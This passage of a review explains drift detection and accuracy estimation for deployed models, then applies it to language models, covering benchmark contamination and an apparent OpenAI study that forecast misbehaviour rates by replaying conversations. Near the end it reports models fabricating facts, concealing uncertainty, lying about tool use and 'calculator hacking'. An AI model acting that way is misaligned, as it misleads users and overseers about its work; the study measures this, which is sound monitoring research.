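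*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) raises a different concern, about models that keep learning from a stream of data. The number of correct alarms correlated statistically significantly with the model's error in 14 of 29 combinations of model, detector and data stream, and in 12 of those 14, error was higher when there were more correct alarms. Perhaps these models discard useful knowledge each time an alarm makes them relearn. The result was sensitive to how the researchers defined a correct alarm, and a correlation doesn't establish that the alarms caused the errors.

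In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches at random from a census dataset, so that there was no drift. With ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2, the stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. The other detectors produced far fewer false alarms in small batches.

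A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss drift. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, maximum mean discrepancy with its default settings almost never detected the shift, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected it on up to 90% of days. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical numbers with and without it, so they don't support that finding.

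### How the detectors compared in 2019

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019) is the best-known comparison of drift tests. The researchers tried many combinations of data reduction and statistical test on two standard collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered the collections by adding noise to some images, rotating some, or removing examples of one category.

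The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each output probability of the classifier already under test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of outputs. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. The classifier two-sample test detected 21% with 100 images and 67% with 10,000. Maximum mean discrepancy on raw pixels detected 28% with 100 images. These detection rates depend on the mixture of shifts, since every good method caught large changes easily and missed faint noise.

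Rabanser and colleagues warned that a detected shift isn't necessarily harmful. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The detectors picked up the shift, but the classifier did just as well. The detectors also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed were random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this difference was also harmless.

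### Do alarms track real losses of accuracy?

The most favourable hospital evidence comes from Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*. They studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their detector applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs, and for changes over time they used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. (Neighbouring windows share 13 days of data, so false alarms from such a monitor would tend to come in runs.)

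The detector reacted when one of the hospitals changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After both changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The detector also reacted when the model was transferred from community hospitals to academic ones, which lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. Across the detected shifts, Subasri and colleagues report a fall in at least one of their two main performance measures. But they chose scenarios they expected to be harmful, so hospitals can't use the study to estimate what share of alarms in routine use would be worth acting on.

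The cases where the detector found no shift are harder to interpret. One was when two hospitals switched to the more sensitive troponin test, the earlier example of concept drift. Another was the COVID-19 period as a whole, although the moving window detected a change in April 2020, during the first wave.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths, then ran it on data from each half-year that followed. The patient data changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell. Standard drift detectors raised more unnecessary alarms than the researchers' own monitor, which is designed to react only to shifts that harm performance.

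They also tested the standard detectors on shifts known to lower accuracy, allowing a false alarm rate of 10%. With 50 tissue images from the new hospital in Camelyon17, a test on the model's outputs raised an alarm 87% of the time, but with ten images it did so only 16% of the time. On CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, it raised an alarm for only 12% of batches of 50 images, barely above the 10% expected with no shift. The absence of an alarm on a small batch is therefore very weak evidence that accuracy has not fallen.

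Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed shifts that couldn't possibly matter. They used two chest X-ray models, each of which summarises an image as 1,024 internal numbers, $h$, and calculates its outputs in a final step as $Wh + b$. If $v$ is a direction for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h+v) + b = Wh + b$$

so moving every image's internal numbers along $v$ leaves every output unchanged. These models have more than 1,000 such independent directions. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six of these harmless changes, and a monitor on the outputs for none.

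The same researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To find out which signals predicted harm, they measured the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The signals from the internal numbers predicted this rise no better than a guess based on the average rise in other cases, while three signals from the outputs did better. However, an internal signal best predicted losses in AUROC. Badea and colleagues used artificial changes and models that performed below their own target on these images, so the ranking may not hold in a working hospital. But the results show that a monitor can predict one kind of loss well and another poorly.

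Output monitoring is the better default for a hospital that cares about the quality of predicted probabilities, because it doesn't flag input changes that don't affect the model's outputs. Like input monitoring, it can't detect concept drift, because the model gives the same outputs for the same inputs even when the correct answers have changed.

A model's inputs can drift while its performance stays steady. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* describes tests on chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, and concludes that performance alone is a poor proxy for drift. A hospital may still want to know that its patients have changed, because the model's performance may hold up through the first few unusual cases but fall when they become common.

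When a detector reports drift, the cause matters more than the size of the drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, customers may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match customers with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. Both can produce the same drift signal, but the first may require retraining the model and the second repairing the data pipeline. Retraining on the faulty zeros would fit the model to data that wrongly shows active listeners as inactive. Engineers can often identify the cause without statistics by checking the logs for a failed match.

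## Estimating accuracy after deployment with few or no labels

Engineers who have traced a drift alarm to its cause still don't know how accurate the model is now. They can measure its accuracy if they have correct answers for a representative sample of recent cases. Otherwise they have to estimate it from the inputs and the model's outputs, which requires an assumption about what has changed.

### Same inputs, different accuracy

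The earlier flu example shows why. A model predicts "no flu" for every patient. In summer, 5% of a clinic's patients have flu and 13.5% have a fever. Some months later, 31% have a fever. Flu season could explain the rise. If 30% of patients now have flu, and fever is as common as before among patients with flu and among those without, then 31% would have a fever and the model's accuracy would be 70%. But the clinic may instead have started turning away some people without a fever. About 30% of patients with a fever would still have flu, as in summer, so only about 10% of all patients would have flu and the model's accuracy would be about 90%. The clinic's records would contain the same mix of inputs and outputs either way, so nobody could tell from them which figure was right.

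*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. Even an evaluator who knows the complete distribution of the old inputs and answers, and the complete distribution of the new inputs, can't work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without an assumption that determines $P(y|x)$ in the new data. Collecting more unlabelled data therefore doesn't help, and no single method can be right for every kind of shift. For example, a method that correctly estimates 90% accuracy under the clinic's new admission policy will be 20 points too high in flu season.

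Concept drift with no change in the inputs is the extreme case. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that every label-free measure changed by exactly zero in tests of such drift in two domains.

### Counting errors as labels arrive

A fraud team that eventually learns whether each payment was fraudulent can count the model's errors. But if it recalculates an ordinary confidence bound after every case, false alarms accumulate as they do with daily drift tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a bound meant to be wrong 10% of the time. The share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

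They replace it with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with a chosen probability, however long the series runs. Their monitor works in three steps:

1. Use labelled test cases to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the model's original error rate.
2. Each time a deployed case gets its label, update a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began.
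3. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the increase in error that the model's owner will tolerate.

If the average error rate never exceeds the original one by more than $\varepsilon$, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$, which the owner chooses. This holds even if the population keeps changing, but it requires independent cases and an error measure with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

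This protection against false alarms can make the monitor miss a real loss of accuracy. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 test cases put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With that margin, a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the monitor raises an alarm only if the lower bound on the new error rate exceeds 17.5%. In the two-hospital example the new error rate is exactly 17.5%, so the monitor would almost never raise an alarm, even though accuracy has fallen by 7.5 points. A larger test set would narrow the margin. The hospital could also set a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 15%, that doesn't depend on the original score.

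When Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on a classifier of handwritten digits, it raised no alarm for most damage to the images. With a tolerance of ten points, only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically consistently raised an alarm, although to a person this looks like the mildest change.

Because the monitor follows an average since the start, a long good period can hide a recent decline. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 500 days to reach 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. This will probably cause a false alarm eventually, but the average wait for one is at least $1/\delta$ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

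### Adding a second model's guesses to a few labels

Labels are often too expensive to collect for every case. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore combine a few true labels with guesses from a second model. For each case, let $\ell$ be 1 if the deployed model is wrong according to the true label, and $\tilde\ell$ be 1 if it is wrong according to the second model's guess. With $N$ unlabelled cases and $n$ labelled ones, the estimated error rate in its simplest form is

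$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i\right)$$

The first sum is a cheap estimate from many cases, and the second corrects its average mistake.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 recent cases and true labels for 200 of them. The deployed model's error rate on the 9,800 unlabelled cases is 12% according to the second model's guesses. On the labelled cases, its error rate is 11% according to the guesses but 15% according to the true labels. The guesses therefore underestimate the error rate by four percentage points, and the corrected estimate is $12\% + 4\% = 16\%$.

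Combining the guesses with the labels makes the estimate more precise. If the guesses missed 12 real errors among the 200 labelled cases and wrongly counted 4 correct answers as errors, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 2.0 points. With the 200 labels alone it would be 2.5 points, and the hospital would need about 320 labels to reach 2.0. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, because the correction uses true labels. Bad guesses can still make it less precise, so Zhang and colleagues multiply the guesses by a weight calculated from earlier data. The weight shrinks towards zero if the guesses don't correlate with the true labels. They then apply the same kind of alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same guarantee on false alarms.

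In the experiments, one labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. In the first experiment below, the images gradually became noisier. In the second, a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, began to receive harder questions at step 200.

| | Error passes the limit | Alarm with guesses and labels | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
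| Language model | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The second model's guesses shortened the delay before an alarm by 12% to 20%. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm in the image test. Alarms for the language model came earlier when the second model was better, on average at step 450 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest of the five models tried. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays.

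### Labels that are late, selective or altered by treatment

Both of these monitors assume that the labelled cases represent recent use. But labels often arrive late, as with the bank that waits a year to learn who defaults. Leest and colleagues also mention fraud, which may be discovered only when a customer reports it. An alarm based on late labels can be statistically sound but reflect the model's accuracy a year ago instead of its current accuracy.

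Some labels also arrive sooner than others. If a borrower stops paying in the third month, the bank learns the outcome then, but it must wait three years to learn that a three-year loan was repaid on schedule. If the bank checks the model's predictions as outcomes become known, the most recently issued loans in its sample will be those that ended early. It can avoid this bias by waiting until every loan issued in a given month has had the same time to run before including any of them.

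Estimating accuracy is harder when a decision determines who gets a label. Suppose a bank's model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 630 of those 700 repay. The model was right about 90% of the people it approved, but nobody knows how many of the 300 it rejected would have repaid. If all of them would have, the model was right about only 630 of the 1,000 applicants. If none would have, it was right about 930. Its overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 63% to 93%, and approving more applicants by the same rule would not narrow the range for those it rejects.

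*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) gives a version of the prediction-powered estimate that reweights labelled cases to match the full mix of inputs. To use it here, the bank would have to assume that approved and rejected applicants with the same records repay equally often. It would also need approved applicants of every type, which it lacks if the model always rejects certain types. Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants would solve both problems, but the bank would lose money on those who defaulted. If it lent to 30 of the 300 rejected applicants and 12 defaulted, it could estimate that the model was right about 120 of the 300. Its estimate of overall accuracy would then be 75%.

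A medical prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would become ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the illnesses. Only 30 patients become ill, so half of the correct warnings look like false alarms in the records. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same effect in hospital readmissions, where clinicians who trust a model arrange more follow-up for patients it rates as high risk.

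Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, point out that a monitor that looks only at untreated patients can still raise too many false alarms if it ignores that most of them had a low predicted risk. They developed a CUSUM chart whose alarm limit adjusts over time, and illustrated it on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They also used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. If doctors treat almost everyone the model flags, few high-risk patients go untreated, so there is little evidence of whether its warnings are still right.

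### Reweighting the old test cases

With no recent labels, an evaluator can reuse the old labelled test set and give more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. This requires the old test cases and a sample of new inputs. The estimate is

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the two-hospital example, group A falls from 80% to 50% of patients, so each of its cases gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. Group B rises from 20% to 50%, so each of its cases gets a weight of 2.5. The weighted accuracy is the correct 82.5%.

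The method assumes covariate shift, and it needs old cases of every kind that now occurs. For label shift, the weights are ratios of outcome frequencies. A clinic can calculate them if it knows how often each outcome produces each symptom. In the flu example, if $q$ is the new share of patients with flu, then $0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.31$, which gives $q = 30\%$ and an estimated accuracy of 70%. Weighting by fever instead gives an estimate of 90%. The clinic has to decide which kind of shift it faces before choosing the weights.

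Large weights make the estimate less certain. The 200 old cases from group B now carry half of the total weight, so the standard error rises from about 0.95 to 1.7 points. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) discusses the same problem in training models, where a few very large weights can dominate. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Hidetoshi Shimodaira's remedy from 2000, which is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A lower power reduces the noise but leaves more of the shift uncorrected.

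A fault in the data can also make reweighting less accurate than assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues tested this on their music streaming example, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged customers who leave with the share of leaving customers whom the model flags. When customers really became less active, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When a software fault set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because reweighting treated active customers with faulty records as if they had stopped listening.

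### Reproducing the fault on old data

Leest and colleagues developed counterfactual model testing to deal with such faults. It needs old labelled data, recent inputs and logs from the software that prepares the data. An engineer who wanted to estimate the current performance of the music service's model would follow these steps:

1. Use the logs to find out what has gone wrong, for example that the system failed to match 30% of customers with their listening records.
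2. Reproduce the fault in the old data, by setting the activity of a random 30% of customers to zero.
3. Reweight the old customers to match the current ones, using only information that the fault did not affect, such as age and country.
4. Run the model on the altered data and score it against the known answers.

The engineer can then repeat the test with one fault repaired to estimate how much the repair would help. The estimate assumes that the logs identify the faults correctly. It also assumes that customers of the same age and country behave as they did before, since the weights can't account for a change within those groups.

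Leest and colleagues introduced faults into real datasets and compared the estimates with the true results. For subscribers with missing data, the new method's estimate of the share of correct answers was off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score of a loan default model with missing data, assuming no change gave the smallest error.

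These tests favoured the method because the researchers gave it information about which faults they had introduced. When they combined four faults and hid some of them from the method, its estimates became worse with each hidden fault. In a 12-week demonstration, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the added faults, at a time when the share of customers who left nearly doubled. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so the operators of a real service would have learned of the fall more than a month later.

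The demonstration still gives good evidence that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, many customer profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little. The largest gain would have come from correcting how the system recorded payment methods. In week 12, fixing out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score slightly.

### Estimates from confidence and agreement

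Reweighting is difficult for images because they have too many pixels for anyone to estimate reliably how common each kind of image is. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues propose, uses only the model's confidence in each answer, such as the highest probability it gives to any category. The evaluator finds the threshold $t$ for which the share of old test cases with confidence above $t$ equals the model's accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy on new cases is the share of them with confidence above $t$. For example, if the model got 90% of the old cases right, and 90% of all the old cases had confidence above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 81% of new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

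The estimate can still be correct if some answers above the threshold are wrong, as long as equally many below it are right. The method assumes that this balance holds on the new data. For natural shifts from ImageNet, the better of its two versions gave estimates that were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 5.8 to 6.5 for four other methods. Average errors were much larger, from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets, for new types of object within familiar categories, such as a breed of dog that was absent from the training images.

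The method can still estimate accuracy correctly when a model relies on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple problem in which a classifier uses one genuine feature and one spurious one. They proved that the estimate stays correct when the spurious correlation weakens or reverses, because the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. But if the genuine feature also covers a narrower range of values in the new data, the estimate can be too high.

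Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several models instead of one. On many image datasets, as Miller and colleagues found, the accuracy of models on shifted data follows a line when plotted against their original accuracy. Fitting that line normally requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues found that the rate at which two neural networks give the same answer follows almost the same line, and anyone can measure agreement without labels. They run at least three networks on old and new data, calculate how often each pair agrees, and fit

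$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. They then put the old accuracy of a model into the same equation to estimate its new accuracy. For the satellite images, agreement gave $a = 0.954$ and $b = -0.121$, which for a model with an old accuracy of 70% implies a new accuracy of 64.8%. The line through the true accuracies gives 63.2%.

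The table compares the average errors that Baek and colleagues measured for a refined version of this method and for average thresholded confidence. The last column shows how well a straight line fits the agreement rates.

| New data | Agreement, error | Thresholded confidence, error | $R^2$ of the agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.993 |
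| Satellite images | 1.3 points | 1.5 points | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs | 5.0 points | 12.1 points | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 points | 11.9 points | 0.226 |

An evaluator can calculate the $R^2$ in the last column without labels, and it gives a warning on the two datasets where the method does badly. Thresholded confidence has no such check. A high $R^2$ still doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because researchers have observed the link between agreement and accuracy but have not derived it. The link holds only for neural networks, and in the clearest counterexample all the networks could keep agreeing after the right answers had changed. Evaluators with only one network can use copies saved at different points in its training, though this raised the average error to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

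### An alarm based on disagreement

Disagreement between equally accurate versions of a model is a sign of errors, as with the loan applicants, so it can also trigger an alarm without an estimate of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used this idea to build disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring (D3M). They train a neural network whose final layer produces a probability distribution over possible scores for each answer, so they can draw many slightly different sets of predictions without training more networks.

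Before deployment, the monitor records, for each of many batches of held-back data, the highest rate at which any set of predictions disagrees with the model's usual answers. It calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if the figure is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values. The false alarm rate should then be about 10% if nothing has changed. The monitor needs no labels after deployment and no access to the training data, which can matter when that data includes private medical records.

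On Camelyon17, where the new hospital's images lower accuracy, D3M raised an alarm for 89% of batches of ten images and 99% of batches of 50. On CIFAR-10.1 it raised an alarm for 74% of batches of 50, compared with 12% for the test on the model's outputs. It was less dependable on records of patients with heart disease, where the detection rate with 50 patients averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten repetitions. Detectron, an older method, had a higher detection rate in most of these tests, but it requires the training data and further training for every check.

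Nguyen and colleagues assume in their proofs that the right answer for each input stays the same. Even then, they point out, if the versions already disagreed as much on the old data as they do on the new, the chance of an alarm can be about as low as the false alarm rate, however many cases the monitor checks. An alarm is also ambiguous, because the deployed model may be the version that is right.

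### Ranking the methods

The ranking below starts with the methods that need the fewest assumptions about the shift. Among methods that use no recent labels, those whose assumptions an evaluator can partly check rank higher, and those that only raise an alarm rank below those that estimate accuracy.

| Rank | Method | Recent labels | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sequential monitoring | All cases, or a large random sample | Late or unrepresentative labels |
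| 2 | Prediction-powered monitoring | A small random sample | Late or unrepresentative labels |
| 3 | Counterfactual model testing | None | A fault missing from the logs, or concept drift |
| 4 | Reweighting | None | A data fault, a new kind of case, or concept drift |
| 5 | Agreement between models | None | Networks that share the same mistakes |
| 6 | Average thresholded confidence | None | Confident mistakes on new kinds of case |
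| 7 | D3M | None | Harmful shifts that don't increase disagreement |

Sequential monitoring comes first only because it uses more labels. With the same small labelled sample, adding a second model's predictions usually gives an earlier alarm and keeps the same guarantee. Only these two of the seven methods can detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same.

The order of ranks 3 to 6 suits records with a modest number of well-understood fields, where an engineer can say what changed and look for evidence of it. For images, agreement and thresholded confidence should rank above reweighting. On natural shifts from ImageNet, Garg and colleagues found that a form of reweighting based on the model's confidence had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 0.8 for their own method.

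A small random sample of labelled recent cases gives a valid interval for a model's accuracy whatever shift has occurred, including a change in the right answers. If the model gets 82 of 100 such cases right, the 95% interval is about 73% to 88%. Label-free estimates can look better, since the best methods were within one or two points of the true accuracy on several benchmarks. But those errors apply to shifts like those in the benchmarks, and a hospital can't tell without labels whether its own shift is one of them.

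## Applying the tests to general-purpose models

A hospital that buys a sepsis model knows what the model is for and what counts as a correct answer. The buyer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can assume much less. The company that trained the model usually also hosts it, discloses little about the training data and can change the model at any time. The earlier tests still apply, but each relies on something this buyer lacks and needs a substitute for.

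### What the earlier tests took for granted

Expected accuracy, $A(p)$, depends on a population of cases $p$. One language model may write software for a bank and sort benefit claims for a government agency, so no single $p$ covers all its work, and its accuracy is undefined until someone specifies a use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists this variety of uses among the barriers to monitoring. One workshop participant complained that every use has its own way of calculating metrics, which makes shared monitoring tools hard to build.

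It is also hard to establish that an input is out of distribution. Hendrycks and Dietterich could ask researchers not to train image models on their corruptions. When a language model's training data is undisclosed, outsiders can't check what it contains, so supposedly unfamiliar test text may have appeared in it many times.

Many tasks have no single right answer. Two letters explaining why an agency refused a claim can both be correct without sharing a sentence, and one wrong date can make either useless. Scoring such outputs takes judgement, and having people do it is slow and expensive.

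Finally, a score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Participants in the workshops mentioned the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors". The experiments on emergent misalignment also showed that an update aimed at one subject can change behaviour in others.

### Questions the model has not seen

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. This is benchmark contamination. Suppose a model can solve a share $a$ of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a random share $m$. Its expected score is

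$$a + m(1-a)$$

A model that can solve 70% of the questions and has memorised a third of the answers scores 80%, but it would score 70% on new questions of the same kind. A confidence interval around the 80% does not account for this gap, because memorised answers count as successes.

One way to look for memorisation is to withhold information that a solver would need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) did this with SWE-bench, a popular test in which a model fixes real bugs in public software projects. They gave models only the description of a bug, without any of the code, and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in SWE-bench, but at most 53% of the time for other projects. The difference suggests that the models remember the SWE-bench projects, though not necessarily the solutions to the test's bugs.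 A SWE-bench score therefore probably overstates how well a model would do on other projects, although a company that works on one of the SWE-bench projects would benefit from the model's memory of it.

Evaluators can also rewrite the questions. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known mathematics test and wrote two new versions of each. The first could still be solved by the original method, while the second contained a small edit that made that method fail. On the second version, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and by 12.9 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some models applied the familiar method even though it no longer worked.

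These drops in score don't measure contamination alone, because the edited questions can also be harder. ImageNetV2 had a similar problem, because the choice of photographs changed average accuracy by about 14 points. An evaluator can separate contamination from difficulty by giving both sets of questions to people, or to an older model whose training ended before the originals appeared. If their scores fall as much as the new model's, the edited questions are probably just harder.

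Keeping test questions secret avoids the need to rewrite them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, begun by the US standards institute in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers can't see. A secret test loses some of its value with use if the evaluator has to send the questions to a model on the developer's servers. A question can also be new to the model without resembling anything a particular customer will ask.

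### From a fixed benchmark to similar questions

NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy matters more for language models than for most other models, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. An evaluator can therefore reduce uncertainty by repeating questions or by adding new ones, with different effects.

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly. Write $B$ for the variance of $p_i$ between questions and $W$ for the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures inconsistency on the same question. With $n$ questions and $k$ independent runs of each, the standard errors are

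$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nk}}, \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/k}{n}}$$

More runs per question can shrink the standard error of benchmark accuracy towards zero, but they can't bring the standard error of generalized accuracy below $\sqrt{B/n}$, where $B$ is the variance in expected score between questions, because the evaluator still has only $n$ questions from a much larger population. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

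NIST found a pair of tasks that shows why the split is useful. A set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. The table below illustrates this pattern with invented variances and 200 questions per task.

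| | Tables ($B=0.10$, $W=0.04$) | Arguments ($B=0.04$, $W=0.10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark standard error, 1 run | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Benchmark standard error, 10 runs | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Generalized standard error, 1 run | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Generalized standard error, 10 runs | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |

Ten runs help a good deal with the arguments. For the tables, an evaluator who wants to know how the model would do on similar questions should spend the money on writing more questions.

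NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest form, the log-odds that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly are

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and the difficulties $b_i$ follow a normal distribution. Using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST got similar estimates of generalized accuracy to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on the added assumptions being roughly right. The difficulty estimates have a use of their own, since they can point to faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the estimated difficulty had only a weak relationship with the difficulty that the question writers had assigned.

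Users' requests may still differ from the questions in any benchmark. The most direct way to remove this difference is to build the test from those requests.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a large-scale test at OpenAI of whether a model's behaviour can be forecast before its release. The team took random conversations between users and an existing ChatGPT model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A third model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the team applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compared the results with the forecasts. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to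 March 2026.

Most of the 20 categories concern safety, but some concern accuracy or honesty. These are the results for GPT-5.4, forecast from conversations with its predecessor GPT-5.2, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
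| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast that lying about tools would triple was correct. Fabricated facts, the category closest to factual accuracy, were forecast to fall by half, but their rate rose by a fifth. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The team fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release and after improving the method.

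To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the test set-up, such as tools that worked differently from those in ChatGPT. These set-up differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. A realistic sample of requests is therefore not enough for an accurate forecast if the software around the model differs from that used in deployment.

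The sample excluded business customers, requests from other companies' software, and conversations with file attachments. The forecasts therefore don't apply to, for example, an agency that feeds scanned claim forms to GPT-5.4 through its own software. When the team replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An organisation that has its own traffic should sample it.

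### Letting another model do the grading

Having people read the replies from 100,000 conversations takes much more work than replaying the conversations, so Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 as the grader. But graders can also make mistakes, and Gupta and colleagues found in their work on misalignment that two graders can give very different error rates for the same answers.

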